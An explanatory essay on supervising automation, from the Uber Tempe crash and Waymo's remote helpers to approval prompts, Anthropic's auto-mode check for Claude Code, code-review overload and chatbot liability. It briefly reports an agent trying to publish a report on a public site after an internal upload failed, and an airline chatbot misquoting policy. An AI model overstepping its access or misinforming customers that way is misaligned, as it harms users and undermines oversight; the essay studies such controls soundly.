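Nineteen minutes earlier, the system had alerted Vasquez that it was switching off, and she took over within 3 seconds. On that trip, she responded promptly to an alert but failed to watch the road without one. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* classes the car as Level 3. Level 4 seems to describe the intended product better, since Uber was designing it to drive a fixed route without help. But Vasquez had the duties of a Level 2 driver, because she had to watch the road constantly and might get no useful warning.

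She had completed the route 73 times with the system on, and Uber's cars had travelled it about 50,000 times. Such experience leads an operator to expect that nothing will happen. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to one person with a simpler tablet, which let the company run more cars.

A camera filmed the operators, but managers seldom looked at the recordings. In the roughly ten months to February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and she had received an award for her performance in late 2017.

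The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, its lack of measures against automation complacency, Herzberg's crossing of the road, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. "Complacency" is an odd word for watching television, which deliberately broke the rules. In the automated car, though, Vasquez could do it for half an hour without consequence, whereas a driver doing the same in an ordinary car would quickly drift out of her lane.

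### The prosecution

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber as a company, but in September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work phone on her knee, which showed a messaging program that Uber's employees used. Soon after the crash, she had told investigators that she was using the tablet, but the tablet's records contradicted this.

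If Vasquez's lawyers were right, a program she used for work had helped to distract her. One of them also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash was bound to happen eventually. The prosecutor answered that her only job was to watch the road.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) left the offence "undesignated", so that a court could later treat it as a misdemeanour instead of a felony. Because the plea settled her legal responsibility without a trial, no jury decided how much of the blame belonged to her employer, which had designed a job few people do well.

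When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and removed the one-second delay. It also installed a camera system that chimed when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent her supervisor a report.

### Monitoring the driver

Many ordinary cars now monitor their drivers too. Older Level 2 systems mostly check for slight pressure on the steering wheel, which shows that a hand is there but not where the driver is looking. Newer ones use a camera to track the driver's eyes. Since July 2026, all new cars sold in the European Union must warn drivers who look away from the road for too long, about 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h.

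The Tempe crash suggests that such a warning works better against a habit of looking away than as a last-second rescue. It would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before the impact, and by the NTSB's calculation Vasquez needed to be braking hard by about 2 seconds before it, so she would have had hardly enough time to react. But the alarm would probably also have sounded during her 26.5-second look away on the first lap, when she or a supervisor still had time to change what she was doing.

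Drivers also learn how to respond to the monitoring system so that they can return to other activities. In a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, 14 people drove Teslas with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, for about a month. Over time they learned to do enough to stop the system's reminders and then went back to what they had been doing. In 2024 the institute rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems, including how well they monitored drivers. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

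Even a perfect eye-tracker cannot measure what a driver expects. Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo had 76 people drive a highly reliable car on a test track and reminded them that they had to supervise it. At the end of the drive, the car failed to avoid a stationary object in its lane. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object because they expected the car to deal with it. They were looking at the object, so a camera would have rated them as attentive.

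### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Good evidence supports automatic emergency braking, which works while a person drives. In American data on police-reported crashes, cars with it rear-end other vehicles about half as often as cars without it. Partial automation, which steers and controls speed for long stretches, has no comparable evidence. In 2024 the IIHS and an affiliated institute published studies of Nissan and BMW systems and found no convincing evidence that the systems prevented crashes beyond those that emergency braking already prevented.

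A real benefit could be hard to detect. Insurers often know that a car has the system but not whether it was on, and drivers use it mainly on motorways, where crashes per kilometre are rare anyway. For the same reason, comparing crashes per kilometre with the system on against all driving in the country makes a manufacturer's system look safer than it is. A fair comparison would match the road, weather, driver and age of the car.

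The benefit may also be small because the driver and the system make each other less effective. The system's steady steering prevents some lapses but allows the driver to have longer ones. Emergency braking is a better use of a buyer's money than partial automation, which at best makes driving more comfortable.

### Advice from a distance

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, chose not to rely on a person behind the wheel. When Google tested a self-driving system for motorways on its own employees in about 2013, cameras recorded some of them using their phones or putting on make-up, and one fell asleep. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that the company had dropped the idea of handing control back to the driver. Its cars now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

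Self-driving cars still sometimes need a person's help. At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, confirmed that some of the staff who help its cars work in the Philippines, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). He said the staff give guidance and do not steer, accelerate or brake. A spokesperson quoted in Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its* (2026) said that they mostly answer multiple-choice questions from the car.

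A car that meets an unfamiliar obstruction might ask a remote worker which of two lanes is open, and the worker checks its camera feeds and picks one. NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines* reports that the car keeps using its own sensors while it waits and can reject the answer. This avoids some of the worst features of a takeover. The worker does not need to recover her driving skill or react within seconds, because the car can usually wait, and a connection delay does not send it off the road.

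Senator Edward Markey objected that the workers might have outdated information or lack American driving licences, and that the connection could be open to attack. Waymo replied that all of them have car or van licences and training in local traffic rules. The claim that the workers do not drive the cars is accurate, but their answers can still cause harm. For example, if a worker mistakenly answers that a stopped school bus does not have its lights flashing, the car may pass the bus while children are crossing.

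Waymo later told Markey that about 70 such workers were on duty at a time for about 3,000 cars, or about one worker for every 43 cars. If each car needed help once an hour and each request took 30 seconds to answer (invented figures), a worker would be busy for about 21 minutes of every hour. But cars in the same city often have trouble at the same time. If a power cut made each car need help every five minutes, the same worker would have more than four hours of work every hour.

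In December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they also sent workers so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited. Whether there are enough workers therefore depends on how many requests arrive in the worst hour and whether the cars can wait out of the way, so the average number of cars per worker is a poor measure.

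### Waymo's crash record

In a peer-reviewed study, Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared the company's crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with police records of human drivers in the same areas. The study covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The researchers restricted the human figures to similar vehicles and roads, gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, and adjusted the count of minor injuries for unreported crashes. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. Waymo's later figures, for 127 million miles up to September 2025, show about 90% fewer of these crashes and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury.

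Small errors in the method could not explain a result this large. The insurer Swiss Re, which worked with Waymo, also found far fewer injury claims in a separate comparison based on insurance records. Still, Waymo's own staff chose the benchmark, and the human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or in old cars without automatic emergency braking. A Waymo car could beat that average and still do worse than a sober, careful driver in a new car. The average is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the service, because it reflects the drivers already on the city's streets.

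The evidence on deaths is weaker because deaths are rare. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The comparison through September 2025 covers less than half that distance. An empty Waymo car was also involved in a fatal crash in January 2025, when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles. Researchers have to decide whether to count such crashes.

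Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. Federal investigators are examining several incidents in which Waymo cars drove past school buses while children were getting on or off. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that it had used a model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph. That comparison starts when the child appeared, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a careful driver might already have been going more slowly near a school.

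The record may also change as the service grows. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the company was deploying cars to 15 American cities, where they kept encountering situations they were not prepared for. Good results in Phoenix are weaker evidence of how the cars will perform in a city with snow, and a bad start in a new city might not show in figures that pool all locations.

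### Waymo, Tesla and Level 3 cars in 2026

Waymo's service is Level 4, so the passenger does not have to watch or take over. The company has the largest public record of driving without anyone at the wheel.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the system in its customers' cars, can handle most of a journey, including city streets, but it is Level 2, so the driver has to watch throughout. Tesla also runs a Robotaxi service, which began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. In January 2026, it started offering some rides there with no employee in the car. Its service in the San Francisco Bay Area started with a person in the driver's seat. Miles with a supervisor are poor evidence about the safety of rides without one, because the supervisor may have prevented crashes. Through 2025, the federal regulator also withheld the descriptions in Tesla's crash reports at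 the company's request, so outsiders could not examine them as they could Waymo's.

Level 3 has made the least progress. Mercedes-Benz sold Drive Pilot, which let drivers look away from the road on certain motorways, at up to 95 km/h in Germany and about 64 km/h in California and Nevada. It cost buyers thousands of euros, worked mainly in slow or heavy traffic, and still required the driver to stay awake. In January 2026 the company said it would leave Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class for the time being, because demand was low and the system was expensive to develop.

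Other manufacturers are still pursuing Level 3. In December 2025 China gave permits to two Level 3 models for limited use in Beijing and Chongqing, and General Motors plans to sell a car in 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. Their engineers will have to build cars that can keep driving themselves throughout a slow takeover. The better a car does this, the closer it comes to Level 4 and the less urgently the driver has to take over.

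## AI agents that work while the user is away

The user of an AI agent that edits files can leave the room, unlike the driver of a partly automated car, because the agent can usually wait for an answer. While she is away, she can't notice mistakes as they happen, so her control depends on when the agent has to stop and wait for her and on what she checks when she returns. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where agents first came into wide use.

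### Read, plan, act, check

Suppose the owner of an online shop learns that some customers paid for delivery twice, and she describes the problem to a coding agent. The agent searches the shop's software for the code that adds up an order and plans a fix, such as adding the delivery charge once, at the end of the calculation. It then edits the code and runs the software's tests, which are short programs that compare the software's output with the right answers. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message and repeats the process. The process ends when the tests pass, when the agent needs the owner's input, or when she stops it.

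Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user wrote about four messages, and the agent took about ten actions in response to each, occasionally more than 100. Anthropic had a language model read the sessions, list the important decisions and attribute each one to the user or the agent. By this count, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A shop owner, for example, would decide that customers must pay for delivery only once, and the agent would choose which file to change.

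People who know the subject give an agent more work at a time. A message from someone the model rated as an expert in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Among sessions that ran into errors, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in a success confirmed by tests, saved work or the user, compared with 4% of novices' sessions. However, the model rated expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

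### Four points of entry

A person can enter this cycle by approving the plan, approving each action, interrupting the agent while it works, or reviewing the finished work.

| | What the user sees | Does the agent wait for her? | What she can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | The intended steps | Yes | All of them |
| Approving each action | One command or edit | Yes | That action |
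| Interrupting | Work in progress | No | Whatever the agent has not yet done |
| Reviewing the finished work | The changes and test results | It has already stopped | Use of the result, but not side effects |

Suppose the agent plans to correct the calculation and then refund the affected customers. The shop owner can object to the refunds without knowing any programming, perhaps because she has already refunded some of those customers by hand. An approval prompt, which asks her to permit one action before the agent takes it, might show her a command that deletes a folder, and she has to know what is in the folder to answer it. If she only reviews the finished work, she can reject the new code, but the refunds may already have gone out.

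An agent that needs approval for each action also gets little done while its user is away, because it stops at each request and waits. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users clicked "approve" so often that they stopped paying close attention, which the company calls approval fatigue. They could avoid the prompts by switching them off or by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where it can do little damage, but they had to configure the sandbox for each new thing they wanted the agent to do.

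### Longer runs and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured how long Claude Code worked after each message before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in 1,000 exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users joined.

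The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic concluded that better models were only part of the cause, and that users were probably also trusting the agent more and giving it bigger tasks. Duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same work sooner. The median shows that most people were hardly away from the agent in early 2026.

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

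This explanation is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. They are separate averages over all of a group's sessions, so the extra interruptions could have happened in sessions where people were still approving each action. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The higher rate is good evidence that experienced users were watching some of the time, but it doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

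The agent also stopped to ask questions, which helps a user who is not watching. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Language models tend to ask too few questions in tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

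### 97% of prompts approved, 39% of plans rejected

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users accepted 97% of approval prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them.

A 97% approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, since a careful user would approve 97 out of 100 commands if 97 were harmless and useful. A user who rejects a plan may also just want a different design, rather than having spotted a danger. Still, a plan describes what the agent intends to do, which users mostly decide anyway, while approval prompts interrupt them dozens or hundreds of times a day, often about technical details they have left to the agent.

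By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python or JavaScript program. Such a rule permits almost anything, because a program in either language can delete files or send them to someone else. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Adding more prompts may therefore reduce oversight.

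On 14 August, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions to "auto mode". An automatic check examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the approval prompts come back. In one case inside Anthropic, the check stopped an agent from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after it had failed to upload the report to an internal drive. In October the company said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

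### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to compare the check with human approval. The testers worked in a coding environment built for the study and knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran even if the tester approved it.

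Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused six that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

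Requiring approval from both the person and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is up from 13.6% with human review alone, but only 0.6 percentage points higher than with the check alone.

The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, or about 5%. Their overall record suggests they would have refused about 16, or 13.6%, if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. The testers and the check probably missed some of the same commands because those commands looked harmless. A second reviewer helps most by making different mistakes from the first. A user who owns the code may know things the testers didn't, such as that a folder contains the only copy of her photographs. The 0.6 points are therefore probably a low estimate of what an owner would add, though she would still have to read the prompt.

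Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change. The testers' decline resembles the vigilance decrement, but unless the researchers chose the position of the dangerous command at random, some of the decline may have occurred because the people who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start. In either case, 17% is a poor result for people who had just begun.

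### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It also decided which commands counted as dangerous, so the check it designed to catch them might do worse on harmful actions that nobody had thought of.

The testers had nothing to lose because the project was imaginary and not their own. People protecting their own work would probably catch more dangerous commands, but even if they caught three times as many, they would stop about 41%, less than half the check's rate. The study is fairly strong evidence that clicking through prompts protects users poorly, though it is weak evidence of exactly how well they review commands.

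The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 and still been unusable. The software company Gusto, which runs auto mode, saw at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. The check therefore lets most work through, but the 10% figure does not show how many blocks were mistakes.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

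A difference in flagging rates could even reverse the result. If, to use invented figures, the safety system flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, there would be 6.3 harmful sessions per 10,000 in manual mode and 7.2 in auto mode. Ruling this out would require the rate of harmful sessions among all sessions, or a trial that randomly assigned users to a mode.

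The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), accepted that the check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but pointed out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. How much that matters depends on how often an agent attempts something dangerous. If a team's agents take 100,000 actions a week and one in 10,000 is dangerous, a check with this miss rate would let through about one dangerous action a week. Human approval at the testers' rate would let through eight or nine, so the team would need backups with either method.

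### When output doubles

Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product. Faster agents make more work for these reviewers, who are often the last people able to catch an agent's mistake.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines AI coding at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of that increase. The study's main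 estimate, which compared each developer with colleagues in the same month, was a rise of 46%. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while its number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

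Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to the reviewers' work:

| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

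The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled, as one would expect if reviewers had run out of time for close reading. However, an approval without a comment can also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, and the automated reviewer may already have pointed out the obvious problems.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, as well as code that works now but will be hard to change later. AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than the same developers' other pull requests of similar size.

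The company had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so its gain in output was probably larger than most companies should expect. The pressure on reviewers is more widespread. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 reviewers reported having more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations working on AI. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the share of pull requests that another person formally reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for all kinds of pull requests, including those with no sign of AI.

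The same analysis found that AI-authored pull requests usually got less human review than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very productive people caused it and that developers in general were not treating AI-authored code more casually.

Reviewers now use AI to cope with the extra work. Of the developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% to decide which changes to focus on. This saves time, but it makes the reviewer's judgement depend on the AI's. If the AI reviewer misses the same fault as the agent that wrote the code, it will direct the human reviewer's attention elsewhere.

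### Agents on a schedule

A coding agent normally starts when someone gives it a task, but other agents start by themselves. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* describes agents that run on a schedule or answer requests in Slack, a workplace messaging program. One of OpenAI's example agents checks employees' software requests against company policy and files tickets with the IT department. In an example for sales staff from The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, an agent checks customers' accounts for new activity and updates an internal site at eight every morning.

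OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* says that the agent asks permission before consequential actions, and that users can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop a task at any time. A user who is asleep can't respond to those requests or intervene. With a scheduled agent, the user approves the plan once, when she sets it up, and then reviews results. She becomes an observer in Feng and colleagues' classification of user roles, even if she was closely involved on the first day.

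A plan that was right on the first day can also go wrong later. If a customer changes its name, for example, the agent might attribute its orders to a different company. With an independent 1% chance of an error each morning, the chance of at least one in a month of 22 working days is about 20%. A user who checks only on Fridays might leave Monday's error on the site for four days, and colleagues might act on it in the meantime. Checking at five past eight every morning would catch it sooner, but the user would then have a daily monitoring task and almost never find anything.

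A better arrangement is for the agent to report exceptions, such as an account it can't match or a total that has changed by more than a set amount. OpenAI (2026) offers large companies a similar product, Presence, whose agents take approved actions and escalate other cases. Escalation only works for problems the agent detects, so someone also needs to examine a sample of the cases it considered routine. Work that ends in a reviewable result is easier to oversee. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and in the morning its engineers find finished pull requests that they can reject before anyone uses them.

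### What workers want from these systems

Workers don't seem to have a general preference for tools or agents. Shao and colleagues surveyed workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations, using a five-level scale from full automation to essential human control. The amount of human involvement workers wanted varied with the task and the worker. In workshops that Woodruff and colleagues held with 54 knowledge workers, participants often expected AI to do menial work under human review, but worried about losing skills.

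For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 workers to find out what people need once their employer has installed an AI system. They divided the systems into three roles. In hospitals, AI was an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and left the decision to a doctor. In banks, it was an "arbiter" that approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain the result. In the remaining workplaces, it was a "manager" that allocated shifts or made recommendations that staff were expected to follow.

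The doctors wanted help checking the machine. A radiologist wanted it to warn him when a scan differed from the images it was trained on, for instance in slice thickness. Bank staff needed reasons they could pass on to customers, including what a rejected applicant could change. One banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Workers under an automated manager wanted to challenge patterns, such as the same person always getting the same station, and some missed talking to a human boss.

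Most of these systems recommended, scored or scheduled rather than carrying out long tasks by themselves, and a study of 16 people can't represent the workforce. But the study helps explain what happens to code reviewers. A developer who approves an agent's pull request is formally like the doctor, because the decision is hers. If she has 40 pull requests to approve before the end of the day, she is closer to the banker, because she has to answer for work she had little chance to judge.

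### Where to put the human decision

Asking less often would probably make people more attentive, but the testers who caught only 17% of dangerous commands early in a session had not yet had time to tire. A prompt also has to concern something the user can judge, and the possible harm has to be large enough to justify the interruption. Designers can therefore place human decisions according to how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. For the online shop, this might produce the following rules:

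| Action | Can the owner undo it? | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a separate copy of the code | Yes | Review the finished work |
| Change delivery charges on the live site | Yes, but customers may already have paid | Approve the new charges in advance |
| Email customers about refunds | No | Approve the text and the recipients |
| Delete the order records and their backups | No | None, because the agent has no access |

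Few actions may need approval under such rules. In its February study, Anthropic had a model classify almost a million actions that agents took through the company's public programming interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes about 40 actions in a session (ten for each of four messages) would have to stop for an irreversible one about once every three sessions. Rates will differ between jobs. An agent that answers customers' letters, for example, does something irreversible each time it sends a reply.

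*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes that designers write such rules down before they build an agent. Its scheme separates actions the agent may take alone, actions it may only propose, and actions it may never take. In the paper's example, a group of agents prepares patients to leave hospital. The agents may read a patient's chart and compare lists of medicines without approval. They may draft the discharge instructions, but a clinician must approve the draft. They may never sign the discharge order, send the instructions to the patient or change a standing prescription.

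The scheme also includes a check on whether the job needs an agent at all. Arora and colleagues reject one for routine code review, where the rules are explicit and a language model that drafts comments would be enough. The scheme is a sensible checklist, developed with two experienced practitioners, but Arora and colleagues have not yet tested it on a working system, and nobody has measured its benefits.

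Designers can also change an action so that it needs less supervision. An agent that works on a copy of the database can't destroy the original, and one that queues refunds until the evening gives the shop owner a day to cancel them. Because malicious instructions could be hidden in the material an agent reads, Willison wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This limits what an agent can do, but it protects the user even when she and the automatic check both miss something. For high-stakes changes to live systems, where such restrictions may be impractical, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

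Finally, an agent needs a rule for what to do when nobody answers. The shop's agent can leave a refund unsent until its owner is back from lunch. But a hospital patient may be waiting to go home, so Arora and colleagues have the agents pass the case to the clinician on call if a time limit runs out. That clinician may know nothing about the case, so she needs the patient's details and an account of what the agents have already tried.

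## Who answers for what the machine does

If a clinician discharges a patient based on an agent's faulty list of medicines and the patient is harmed, somebody has to answer for it. The agent can't, because it owns nothing, no court can punish it, and the law does not count it as a person. Shneiderman argued in 1997 that responsibility always lies with people, but that doesn't settle which people. The law has two long-established ways of deciding this, one for tools and one for delegates.

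### Liability for tools and for delegates

The user of a tool answers for how she uses it, and the maker answers for its defects. A driver who steers a working car into a wall pays for the wall, but if the brakes failed because of a bad design, the manufacturer pays. Courts disagree about what makes a design defective. Florida uses two tests: whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether its risks outweighed its benefits.

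People who delegate a task are answerable for what others do on their behalf. A collector who sends someone to bid at an auction must honour the bids he makes within her instructions. She may also have to honour a bid above her limit if she gave the auctioneer reason to think the bidder had authority to make it. Employers are generally liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work. The delegate remains liable too, so the collector can recover her loss from a bidder who ignored her limit.

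Neither pattern fits well when software chooses the steps. Suppose an office manager tells an agent to reorder five boxes of printer paper and it orders 500. Under the tool pattern, she is responsible for the order, although she never chose that number. She could blame the maker, who would reply that every such system makes occasional mistakes and that the manual included an instruction to check.

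The delegation pattern makes it clearer to the paper supplier who is responsible, because the office sent the agent and has to deal with the order. But the office can't recover its loss from the agent as it could from a disobedient employee. It can only turn to the company that sold the agent, whose contract may exclude most claims. And if a court decided that the office was not bound because the agent had gone too far beyond its instructions, the supplier would be left without a buyer.

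### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in 2024, a company tried to use this gap. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that its reply linked to a page with the correct policy.

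Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument remarkable and wrote that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

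Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline owed its customer a duty of care but carelessly gave misleading information, and the customer lost money by reasonably relying on that information. He saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

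The airline would probably have lost under either pattern. A company normally answers for a ticket-desk employee who misquotes its policy, so comparing the chatbot to a "servant" did not help the airline. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, accordingly treats the decision as a small step from earlier law on people's liability for their pre-programmed tools. The ruling also came from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts don't have to follow it.

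A case against a careful company would be harder to decide. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so Rivers easily found that it had not taken reasonable care. Suppose another airline tested its language model thoroughly, and the model still misquoted the policy once in 10,000 conversations. The airline could argue that it was not negligent, and a customer who had done nothing wrong might have to bear the loss. She would do better to argue that the chatbot had made her an offer, since a company generally has to honour its offers however carefully it prepared them.

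### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Moffatt* only the airline could sensibly have paid. In the Florida case *Benavides v. Tesla*, two parties could be held responsible: a driver who was not watching the road and the company whose system was steering. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home through Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through a stop sign at about 62 mph (100 km/h). The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

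McGee had broken almost every condition for using Autopilot. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the instructions limited Autopilot to divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic. The speed limit was 45 mph, and McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla (2025) argued in a court filing that he alone had caused the crash, that no car in 2019 could have prevented it, and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

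The plaintiffs alleged that Autopilot had three design defects: drivers could turn it on where it was not designed to work, it checked their attention only through their hands on the wheel, and its emergency brakes responded only to objects in the car's lane. The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately.

The evidence about attention was the most damaging. If McGee ignored the warnings, the car gave him a "strikeout" and switched Autopilot off, but he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. According to Marquette Law School, he collected 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, but Tesla dismissed this as speculation.

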